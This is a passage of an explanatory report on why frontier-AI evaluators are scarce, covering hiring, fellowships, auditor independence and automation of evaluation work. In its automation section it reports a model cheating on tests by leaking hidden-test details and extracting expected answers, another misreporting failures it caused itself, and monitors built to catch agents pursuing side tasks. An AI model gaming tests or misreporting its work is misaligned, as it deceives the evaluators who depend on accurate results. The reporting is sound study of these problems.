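Industry is not absorbing every additional AI researcher, as universities are also expanding. Stanford HAI reports that the United States and Canada had 6,683 computing faculty in 2024–25 and are projected to have 7,501 two years later. These academics could teach experimental design and measurement to many future evaluators, but few have the access needed to teach the rest of the job.

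### What job adverts can and cannot measure

Organisations that employ evaluators also compete for staff with the rest of the economy. In 2025, 2.5% of US job adverts mentioned AI skills, 55% more than a year earlier, according to *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) by Lightcast, the labour-market data company that supplies the index's figures on adverts. Nearly 90,000 adverts, or 0.23%, mentioned AI agents, up from 0.06% a year earlier. Some of these employers want engineers who can connect a model to tools and keep it working, and those engineers could also build an evaluator's scaffold.

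Employers seem to be competing mainly for people with experience. Stanford HAI reports that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% from 2024, even as demand for AI skills has grown. An evaluation organisation willing to train beginners would probably find plenty of young programmers looking for work.

Job adverts provide very little information about evaluators in particular. According to *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Lightcast monitors more than 300 AI skills in ten groups, none of which is for evaluation or safety. The closest group is "AI ethics, governance, and regulations", which appeared in 0.05% of US adverts in 2025.

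Even 0.05% of all adverts is still roughly 19,000. California's 170,881 AI adverts were 17.18% of the national total, so the United States had about 995,000 AI adverts. These made up 2.56% of all adverts, so there were about 39 million adverts in total. If only a few hundred people in the world evaluate frontier models, nearly all of those 19,000 adverts must be for other work, such as making sure that a bank's use of AI complies with the law.

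Some evaluation jobs would not appear in that group, because an advert asking for Python and machine learning looks like thousands of others, even if the job is to test models for dangerous abilities. Another 200 adverts for evaluators would add 0.0005% to the national total, too little to show in a figure with two decimal places.

Even a perfect count of evaluation adverts could mislead. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* replaces three separate adverts, for research engineers and scientists, machine-learning researchers, and research leads. A count would show two fewer adverts, although METR had not reduced its hiring. The Lightcast figures are good evidence that demand for related skills is growing, but they can't show whether there is a shortage of evaluators.

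### People who move the other way

Some experienced people leave the companies for evaluation organisations. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that he would soon join METR. He argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and he was pessimistic about restraint "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". He wanted to show that independent checks were possible, and pay was not among his reasons for leaving.

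International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Josh Engels of Google DeepMind was also moving to independent safety research. By November, METR's staff page listed him among its 25 technical staff.

These moves do not increase the number of people who understand frontier models, and a company's safety team weakens when a good researcher leaves. But they bring inside experience to organisations that can hardly gain it any other way. METR is small enough that a few recruits make a real difference.

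More employees of frontier developers may be willing to leave to work in evaluation. 金融界 reports that more than 1,300 of them signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI development may already be moving too fast for humans to control. Many of the signatories probably aren't suited to evaluation, and signing a letter is a much smaller step than resigning. But if 1% of them moved, that would be 13 people, equal to about half of METR's technical staff.

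Evaluators also leave for other employers. Michael Chen, who worked on outside evaluations at METR, is now a science adviser working with California's state government, according to *Michael Chen*, a profile published by the research fellowship programme MATS. METR has to fill his position, though the state gains someone who knows what a good evaluation looks like.

### Location, nationality and clearance

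An experienced evaluator may still be unable to take a particular job. METR's March 2026 research advert was for on-site work in Berkeley, so a researcher settled in London or Bangalore would have to emigrate. For its internship, METR says only that it "may be able to" sponsor a visa. Britain's institute requires security vetting for some jobs, which can exclude experts who have not lived in the UK for long enough.

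Deeper audits could bring stricter rules. Brundage and colleagues expect that their highest level of audit might require security clearances and auditors from several countries. They also point out that export controls can limit what information foreign nationals may see. These controls could therefore prevent an excellent evaluator on an international team from reading the most important document.

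Several mild restrictions can exclude most candidates when an employer applies them together. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 300 experienced evaluators. Half can work in the right country, 80% of those can pass the vetting, and 60% of the remainder have no conflict of interest, which leaves 72. The true proportions are unknown and would vary from job to job, but the example shows why a global estimate of the supply can be far larger than the number of people one employer could consider.

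For METR and Apollo, which can set most of their own rules, eligibility is probably a smaller cause of the shortage than access or competition. It matters more for governments and for legally required audits.

### Can a former employee be an independent auditor?

People with inside experience usually got it by working for the companies that auditors examine. A former employee may own shares that would lose value if an audit delayed a product, or may be reluctant to criticise old friends. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid annoying it. Assigning former employees to audit a rival instead does not remove the conflict of interest if they still own the shares, because a harsh report on the rival could raise the shares' value.

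One objection to requiring strict independence is that it can produce incompetent auditors. The person most likely to notice a gap in a company's monitoring system may be someone who helped build it. An auditor who has never worked with such a system might accept a reassuring explanation that a former employee would recognise as incomplete.

The new Illinois law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence and for screening out conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins explain that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result. An auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

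A new audit firm might struggle to meet that last condition, because it needs experience with experts to win its first audit but needs the prospect of audits to attract them. Contracting counts toward the condition, so the firm could hire a few specialists for smaller projects before the first audits in 2028. An accounting firm could do the same, but it would be hiring from the same small group of specialists as everyone else.

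Evaluation organisations have adopted different rules on conflicts of interest. METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, and it promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. Apollo charges the companies it evaluates the market rate, but its payment does not depend on the result, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. METR therefore depends on donors rather than client fees, while Apollo can use its fees to pay evaluators but has a commercial relationship with the companies it tests.

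Apollo's rule about individual staff excludes more people as Apollo hires more former employees of AI developers. If five people on a team of 20 held shares in one developer, only 15 could work on that developer's evaluation. Selling the shares would solve this, but Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that many frontier developers were privately owned, which makes it hard for former employees to sell at short notice.

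A cooling-off period, during which former employees may not audit their old company, gives loyalties time to fade, but the knowledge that makes these people useful also goes out of date. In roughly one year, the best time horizon that METR had measured rose from 59 minutes to about 12 hours. Someone who waited that long could return to find different models and a new monitoring system.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise for cases where a long wait would exclude too many people. A recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, while a lead auditor with no shares in the company takes responsibility for the conclusions. Everyone would disclose any shares they held. For example, a former Anthropic engineer could explain where the company's monitoring logs are likely to be incomplete, and somebody else could decide how much that matters.

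They acknowledge that the lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a rule that has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead auditor a reason to check the work, but only someone who knows enough about frontier models can check it properly. With this compromise, each audit needs fewer independent experts, but still at least one.

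## Why are applicants turned away while employers report a shortage?

Most applications to enter AI safety fail. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reviews about three years of writing on hiring and training in the field. It reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, although 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to complete one in 2026. Many programmes also leave some places unfilled. These figures, like nearly all the evidence on hiring, cover AI safety in general and do not separate out evaluators.

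An applicant's chance of getting a place is better than acceptance rates suggest, because people apply to several programmes. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, cites estimates of 3% to 10% for selective full-time programmes, around 20% for part-time remote ones and 1.6% for Anthropic's. Someone with a 5% chance at each of eight programmes would have a 34% chance of getting into at least one if the results were independent. But an applicant rejected by one programme for weak coding will probably be rejected by the next for the same reason, so many people get no place at all.

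Job applicants face similar odds. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. An employer with that many applicants could still be short of staff, either because few of them can do the job or because the employer fails to recognise those who can.

### Which researchers employers wanted in 2024

The fellowship programme MATS has interviewed employers about this twice. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) report on 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 to 120 minutes, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They sorted researchers into three types:

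- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and use each result to design the next.
- **Connectors** turn theoretical ideas into new research agendas.
- **Amplifiers** know enough about research to be useful researchers, but are best at managing people and projects.

On an evaluation team, an iterator might spend months improving the elicitation of one model, a connector might invent a new way to measure a dangerous ability, and an amplifier might run the team.

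| Employer or funder | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier developers | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at frontier developers had long lists of experiments and needed people to run them. Small organisations usually pursued one founder's idea and had little use for someone with a different one. But many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to be connectors. Some were turned away because they offered new agendas to employers who wanted help with existing ones.

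One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a good objection, because a connector who founds an organisation creates jobs for iterators that cannot appear in a survey of current vacancies.

A reader from Anthropic's interpretability team questioned the ranking for frontier developers, because that team considered managers its most important hires. yams replied that one manager makes room for five to ten iterators. An employer with no managers to spare may therefore need ten iterators but be unable to hire any until it hires a manager.

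### Too few people to supervise the juniors

By late 2025, a shortage of supervisors had become the main finding. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, which describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The interviewees said that many talented juniors were entering the field but that organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Employers therefore hired mainly people who could work with little supervision.

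MATS has an interest in such findings, because it trains researchers and published both studies with an appeal for donations. But the finding about supervisors is more credible than most, since a programme that produces mainly junior researchers gains little by reporting that employers cannot take them on. The same study's claim that fellowships play a "crucial role" in hiring deserves more caution.

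An invented example shows why employers reject people who could do useful work. Suppose an hour of a senior evaluator's time is worth three hours of a junior's, and each junior does 35 useful hours of work a week. Then:

net gain per junior = 35 − 3 × weekly hours of supervision

Suppose also that the team has three senior evaluators who can each spare ten hours a week for supervision, or 30 hours in total.

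| Supervision each junior needs | Net gain per junior | Juniors the team can supervise | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours a week | 29 hours | 15 | 435 hours |
| 5 hours | 20 hours | 6 | 120 hours |
| 10 hours | 5 hours | 3 | 15 hours |
| 12 hours | −1 hour | 2 | −2 hours |

A junior who needs 12 hours of supervision would leave the team worse off even if they worked for free. One who needs ten hours is worth hiring only if nobody better is likely to apply soon, because the same supervision could support five people who need two hours each. The team may therefore turn away a capable applicant, leave the post open and truthfully report that it cannot find anyone suitable.

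If a donor doubled the team's salary budget, the team could hire more juniors but would still have only 30 hours of supervision. Hiring a senior evaluator away from another organisation would only move the shortage there. Training juniors would eventually produce more supervisors, but the employer that pays for the training may lose them to a competitor just as they become useful.

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in a podcast interview around the start of 2026 (*Cognitive Revolution's Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 direct reports, and that one at Anthropic once had as many as 18. Spending an hour a week with each of 18 people would take up almost half of a 40-hour week. Kidd said that such teams look for recruits who can soon lead others.

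Employers cannot tell from a CV how much supervision an applicant will need, but someone who has worked with the applicant can. This is why, according to MATS, employers trust the word of a researcher they know more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. A capable applicant who has never worked with anyone the employer knows is therefore at a disadvantage.

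A shortage of supervisors does not explain every rejection. Some large organisations had enough work and supervisors for more staff but could not get internal approval for new posts. Frontier developers also fill many engineering jobs from their own workforce, because the work requires experience with their internal systems. MATS says outsiders can still be considered for safety research roles if they have, for example, expertise in evaluating language models.

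### How hard is it to judge research taste?

Research taste, the ability to choose questions, scope a project and set priorities, reduces the need for supervision more than any other skill. MATS calls it perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. It also matters more as AI systems take over routine work, which is one reason employers expected to need fewer juniors within two to five years.

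Experienced researchers often disagree about what good taste is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

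Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident, and there were just 65 such comparisons. When the scores also differed by at least two points out of five, agreement was around 80%.

So experts can often tell a very good proposal from a poor one, but not a good one from a slightly better one. The proposals all came from the same model, so they may have been more alike than proposals from people would be. Judging an applicant's taste is probably even harder, because the employer sees only one or two of their ideas. If two good researchers would choose different applicants, a rejection by one of them is weak evidence that the applicant lacks taste.

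### The people who are hardest to find

Żurek says research managers are particularly scarce. They help other researchers plan projects, meet deadlines and solve problems, and don't have to be great researchers themselves. Kidd compared hiring them to hitting two bullseyes, because they need both research experience and people skills. Some employers in the 2024 study thought people with a strong research vision tended to be unwilling to compromise, so they prioritized people skills.

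Security specialists are also in demand. Żurek cites an analysis in which almost half of the AI company jobs listed on 80,000 Hours' job board required information-security skills, yet very few programmes train people for this work. Some of these jobs involve protecting the company's models from theft, so AI companies compete with evaluation organisations for the same people.

People with both technical and policy knowledge are scarce too, though Żurek found little public evidence on this and relied partly on unpublished data. A strong programmer may not know which government agency has authority over a problem, or how a bill becomes law. MATS's interviewees thought people learn this mainly by working in government. Many of the jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship.

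Senior operations staff, such as heads of operations, determine how fast an organisation can grow. Without a good head of operations, a research director may spend the week on contracts and recruitment instead of supervising. Żurek heard that employers wanted people with both experience and a commitment to AI safety, but mostly found committed juniors or experienced people without that commitment.

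### Are generalists scarce or overlooked?

People disagree most sharply about generalists, meaning programme managers, operations staff, recruiters and others who keep research organisations running. In April 2026, two organisations that train people for AI safety called generalists the field's biggest talent gap. They said a research vacancy typically attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy often attracts hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the core requirements. They counted about seven fellowships for generalists, which take around 300 fellows a year, and about 20 fellowships for researchers. They were announcing a new programme for generalists at the time, so they had a reason to stress the gap.

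If a research vacancy really attracts dozens of qualified people, the shortage must be limited to the most senior researchers. MATS's interviews also suggest this.

Whether generalists are scarce depends partly on the core requirements, which include a strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. Żurek, who was on a fellowship for "fieldbuilders" (people who recruit, train and connect others in the field), wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety. Readers disagreed, and one pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group with chapters in every state, and to the labour, health and civil-rights movements, which employ thousands of organisers. Żurek replied that such people exist but employers have no obvious place to look for them.

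That reply supports much of the objection, because not knowing where to look is a different problem from having looked everywhere. The remaining question is how long an outsider needs to learn the field. In a small set of interviews with AI safety organisations in 2026, several people thought a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks for most generalist roles. One organisation had hired somebody with no experience of AI safety for a senior role dealing with other institutions, and was very pleased with the result. The interviewees disagreed about research managers. One thought a good project manager would struggle without a research background, and another thought seniority mattered more.

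Generalists with an ordinary professional background therefore seem more overlooked than scarce, although one successful hire is weak evidence. There is a stronger case that research managers, who have to notice when an experiment is going wrong, are scarce.

### Do employers choose badly?

Experienced applicants describe hiring processes that would deter many good people. Two career changers interviewed 18 professionals who were trying to enter AI safety or had recently done so. The interviewees had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, government and technology. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer did not know their earlier work. Separately, several people in AI safety told a public-health worker with over 20 years' experience, mostly in government,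 that former government employees were too rigid for the field.

The interviewers found most of these people through an earlier article about how hard it is to get into the field, so their sample probably contains too many frustrated applicants. The interviewers were also trying to enter the field. But hiring managers confirmed part of the applicants' account. One said that at least 20 applicants in each round looked immediately qualified. If there is one post, at least 19 of those applicants will be rejected for reasons that have little to do with competence.

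Applications take a lot of time to write and to review. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, including a three-hour work test. A recruiter would need 56 hours to spend five minutes on each of those 670 applications, but less than six hours to spend 30 seconds on each. A recruiter reading that quickly is likely to rely on familiar names and programmes, which favours people already in the field.

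Even careful selection misses many good people. Żurek notes that the best methods of assessing candidates are only moderately correlated with job performance. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 30 places on a programme, and the correlation between their scores and their later performance is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, the programme will reject about 24 of the 30 best applicants. Choosing at random would reject about 29.

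The programme would still have reason to be satisfied, because the people it accepted would, on average, perform better than about 87% of all applicants. It would never find out how good the other 24 might have been.

A small exercise suggests that first impressions are unreliable in AI safety too. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) quotes a senior researcher who compared early and later estimates of the promise of 60 juniors he or she had met. The average estimate hardly changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and most scores were between 5 and 8. The two people who turned out best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The numbers are rough because the researcher reconstructed the early estimates from memory.

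In the same post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, lists her own rejections. No large technology company interviewed her for an internship, and an AI lab where she had a temporary role offered her a very junior operations job instead of extending it. As a manager, she felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after long work trials. She wanted to know how fast someone would improve, but their performance depended partly on how much attention she gave them. An organisation short of supervisors may therefore also get worse evidence about the people it tries out.

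### Favoured countries and networks

Other critics say employers look in too few places. One reader of Żurek's review complained that "talent" usually means people in the United States and Europe, especially the UK, and that the few programmes open to the rest of the world want technical applicants. In interviews with a handful of AI safety organisations, personal connections were the most common way to fill generalist and operations jobs. Referrals are a sensible response to unreliable CVs, but a researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo has fewer chances to meet someone who could refer them.

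Some qualified academics probably also never wanted to apply. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics regarded research on aligning AI with human intentions as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models, compares their suspicion to what people feel about someone recruiting for a religion.

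### The employers' reply

Employers blame the quality of applicants. According to Kidd, hiring managers told MATS that they had the money and a clear need, "but people are not at our bar". Some organisations also report CVs so closely fitted to the job advert that they could not be genuine, and applicants who could not discuss the experience they had listed. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. If CVs can make candidates look either better or worse than they are, long tests and trusted references are easier to justify.

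Employers also have good reason to worry more about hiring a bad applicant than about rejecting a good one. A bad hire uses up scarce supervision, while employers don't see what they lose when they reject a good applicant. For the field as a whole, that loss matters just as much, particularly if the applicant would have become a supervisor.

Scarce supervision and unreliable selection can both contribute to the problem. Scarce supervision largely determines how many juniors an employer can take, while unreliable selection affects which ones it takes. Better selection would therefore raise the quality of the people hired, but it would increase their number only where employers are leaving posts empty or where it found people who need less supervision. Some fellowships do not fill their places, which suggests that better selection could increase the number somewhat.

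More data could show which explanation matters more. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, suggests recording how long vacancies last, how often employers readvertise them and why each search failed. She found no public test of whether the field lacks talent or the capacity to absorb it.

### What happens to the people who get in?

Fellows from MATS, the best-known programme, seem to do well. It had trained 446 fellows by the beginning of 2026, and it says that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. The 80% includes independent researchers living on grants, so it is not the share hired by employers.

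Older figures show how much such percentages depend on who responds. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, but only 72 people, or 46% of the alumni contacted, responded. That means about 157 alumni were contacted and 56 reported doing alignment work. The share among all those contacted could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. A later survey had 123 respondents, but *Where do MATS alumni go* warns that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

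Żurek points out that MATS is unusually prestigious, and expects lower figures for short or remote programmes and for those that admit people less committed to the field. A review of over 600 alumni of nine fellowships also found that about 80% were working in AI safety, but its author decided partly by eye who counted, and a third of the alumni were from MATS. About 11% of all the alumni had gone on to another fellowship, which suggests that one is not always enough to get a job.

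None of these figures shows what effect the fellowships had. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. MATS reported in 2024 that 30% of its alumni would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That may be true of some, but motivated people don't necessarily have a mentor, and mentoring is much of what MATS provides.

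Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the careers of people who narrowly got into a programme with those of people who narrowly missed. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so any later difference in their careers would mostly be due to the programme. Each programme has few applicants near its threshold, so several would have to pool their data. Kidd was reluctant to choose fellows at random for a study, because mentors are volunteers who want the strongest applicants, and strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Thomas-Walters's comparison doesn't require random selection, because it can use the scores that programmes already have for past applicants.

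### Trials, references and senior entrants

Some of the employers MATS interviewed want longer trials. They said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others proposed four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Short trials would help unknown applicants most, provided the trials are paid, since an experienced professional with a family can rarely give up a job for an unpaid month.

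MATS also suggests that mentors fill in a standard assessment of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers could then compare fellows from different programmes, as long as mentors use the scale consistently. The disagreements in the TASTE study suggest that mentors would need practice and discussion first. Standard assessments would not help people who never get a mentor.

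The post *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for strong applicants they reject, so that the next programme can spend less time screening them. This would take little effort and use information that programmes now discard. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) offers template letters that direct people to other opportunities and ways to improve.

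Several new programmes might add supervisors, which better screening does not. According to Larkin, the MATS Residency takes up to 30 researchers a year and pays them $155,000 to $285,000 a year to pursue their own agendas for 6 to 24 months. If ten of 30 residents went on to supervise four juniors each, they would create 40 supervised posts. MATS also added a track for founders and fieldbuilders in autumn 2026. Anthropic has started a residency for established technical leaders, and a fellowship called M3 is for senior security professionals.

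An employer could add capacity sooner by hiring research managers, who can come from other fields if the employer doesn't require them to be leading researchers. Kidd says that Google separates managing people from managing research, and that MATS tries to do something similar. In the example above, if a research manager provided five of the ten hours of supervision that each junior needs, the three senior evaluators could support six juniors instead of three. Money for a research manager, unlike more money for junior salaries, would let the team hire some of the applicants it now turns away.

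## How much of the evaluators' work can AI systems do?

AI systems can already run tests, write test code, search for known kinds of failure and mark answers against a clear standard, which is much of the work that employers give to junior evaluators. They are much worse at deciding what to test and interpreting surprising results. Automation therefore reduces the need for people who carry out evaluations much more than the need for people who design and interpret them.

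### Tasks with a clear standard

Inspect and similar software can run a set of tests automatically, but people still decide what is worth running. In January 2026, METR re-measured the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed changes to their scaffolds, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

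AI systems are good at writing the code for a test because a computer can run the code and check the result, and developers can use the same automatic checks to reward a model during training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that AI may not have improved as fast at tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it was substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, but still considered it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

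Automated red-teaming also beats human red-teaming on several standard benchmarks. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, cites studies in which automated attackers found more vulnerabilities than people did, faster and at lower cost. Models can watch for known kinds of misbehaviour too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviewed the actions of AI agents to flag any agent pursuing a second task besides its assigned one. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent, so evaluators would have to retest it whenever a stronger agent appeared.

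Grading is easiest to automate when the question is narrow. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three AI models grade 3,000 chatbot messages from conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. The models agreed well on whether a user was in a crisis that needed a human to step in. Their mistakes tended to be false alarms, which are safer than missed crises.

A clear standard helps less when a model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) began to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. The resulting time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating.

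Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. None of these is clearly right, because the model might have solved some of the 20 if it hadn't cheated. A program can apply any of the three rules, but an evaluator has to choose one and justify the choice.

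### Tasks that need judgement

For the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reported that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR uses a similar exercise before some releases. In September, one of the five tasks it gave Claude Opus 5.5 was a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

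This is good evidence that models could not yet replace the people who design METR's evaluations, but weak evidence of how long that will last. METR rated the newest models, including Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models could presumably clear this bar without being good enough for METR to use. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that the update included only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

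Epoch AI's tests gave similar results. In November, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 met an average of 82% of the requirements on Epoch's marking scheme, and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. Two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system meant to review work.

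In the October round of tests, GPT-6 Astra made an error that would be especially damaging in an evaluation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If the models could solve 70% of the problems, and the token limit affected all problems equally, they would score only about 55%.

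A score of 65% or 82% does not mean that AI can do that share of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of October's work if a person had submitted it. They had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

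Unreliable output can still save time if it is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours, an AI system's attempt is usable with probability *p*, and checking the attempt takes *r* hours. Trying the AI first takes *r* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours on average, which is less than *T* whenever:

*p* > *r* / *T*

Making a chart that takes an hour to make and three minutes to check is worth delegating to an AI system if more than 5% of its attempts are usable. The threshold is also 5% for an evaluation that takes 80 hours to design and four hours to review, and it may be lower in practice because a rejected design can contain a good idea. AI systems could therefore start to save evaluators time while most of the evaluations they design are still bad.

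But most researchers can see that a chart is cluttered, whereas it takes an experienced evaluator to spot a subtly flawed test. If exactly 5% of designs were usable, a senior evaluator would spend 80 hours reviewing 20 designs to find a usable one, the same time it would have taken to write it.

### How far models have come since 2025

In the consultancy trial by Schons and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 attempted the same unlearning task as the eight firms. A member of METR's technical staff helped to run the models. All 16 attempts, eight per model, scored between 30% and 40%, below the 50% needed for even a conditional recommendation.

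Most of the agents wrote the required code, connected it to the existing software and described it clearly. Few ran the unlearning to completion, and none did the final check of whether further training restores the knowledge.

Models have since become able to complete much longer tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon grew about 17-fold in 15 months.

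In the trial, each firm had two people for three days, or up to 48 hours of work. With the average slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives a model with GPT-5's horizon about a 7% chance of completing a 48-hour task, and a model with a 40-hour horizon about 46%. These percentages are only approximate because the trial gave marks for partial success, but the 2025 scores are still poor evidence of what current agents could do. A fair repeat would need a new task, because Schons and colleagues published theirs and newer models may have trained on it.

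### Fewer evaluators, or more experienced ones?

The simplest argument that automation will ease the shortage is that each evaluation will take fewer hours. Suppose an evaluation takes 100 hours, and AI tools cut the time spent running the tests by 90%.

| Work | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out tests | 60 | 6 |
| Design and interpretation | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |

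With the same saving, the audits in the earlier base case would need about 15 full-time people instead of 33. An organisation the size of METR could test twice as many models without hiring anyone. If the tools also sped up design and interpretation, the saving would be larger.

But the remaining work is the kind employers find hardest to hire for. Before automation, about 20 of the 33 people would run tests and 13 would design and interpret them. Afterwards, two would run tests and 13 would still design and interpret them. Cheaper evaluations might also increase demand. If customers ordered twice as many, the total number of people needed would rise from 15 to about 30, nearly the original number, and the number of experienced people needed to design and interpret tests would rise from 13 to 26.

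Senior evaluators probably also gain more from AI tools than juniors. They can give a well-chosen experiment to several agents and notice when one returns a suspicious result. A junior with the same tools may produce more work but accept a plausible mistake that a senior evaluator then has to find. If employers come to need fewer juniors, as the people MATS interviewed expected, newcomers will have to direct and check agents almost from the start, which is a higher standard than following instructions and writing good code.

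People also learn to be senior evaluators by working in entry-level posts. Someone who has repaired 50 broken tasks has a good idea of what can go wrong with the next one. Continuing the example, suppose that a fifth of the juniors become senior each year and a tenth of the seniors leave. The 13 seniors would need 1.3 replacements a year, and twenty juniors would supply four. Two would supply only 0.4, and the senior group would slowly shrink.

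This is not inevitable. A junior who can run an experiment in a day instead of a month sees many more results and may learn faster. Reviewing an agent's work could also be good training, if someone tells the junior which errors they missed. Employers could also keep training posts open even when AI could do the work more cheaply, though each has a reason to leave that expense to its competitors.

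Over the next few years, automation seems more likely to raise the standard than to end the shortage. Employers already have plenty of applicants for junior work, so automating that work would do little to relieve the shortage. That would change if models became good at designing evaluations, which their improvement over the past year makes a real possibility.

### Harms that nobody listed

Gaikwad accepts that automated attackers outperform human red-teamers on benchmarks, but argues that the humans are still needed. Every benchmark fixes in advance which harms, attacks and settings count. An automated attacker can search that list more thoroughly than people can, but a more thorough search does not reveal harms missing from the list. The standard benchmarks are mostly in English and reflect American, British and other Western assumptions, so Gaikwad expects the missing harms to be concentrated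 in other languages and places.

Gaikwad compares this with two older fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. Then in 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment or human procedures. Better mathematical tests would not have prevented it. In medicine, manufacturers had calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

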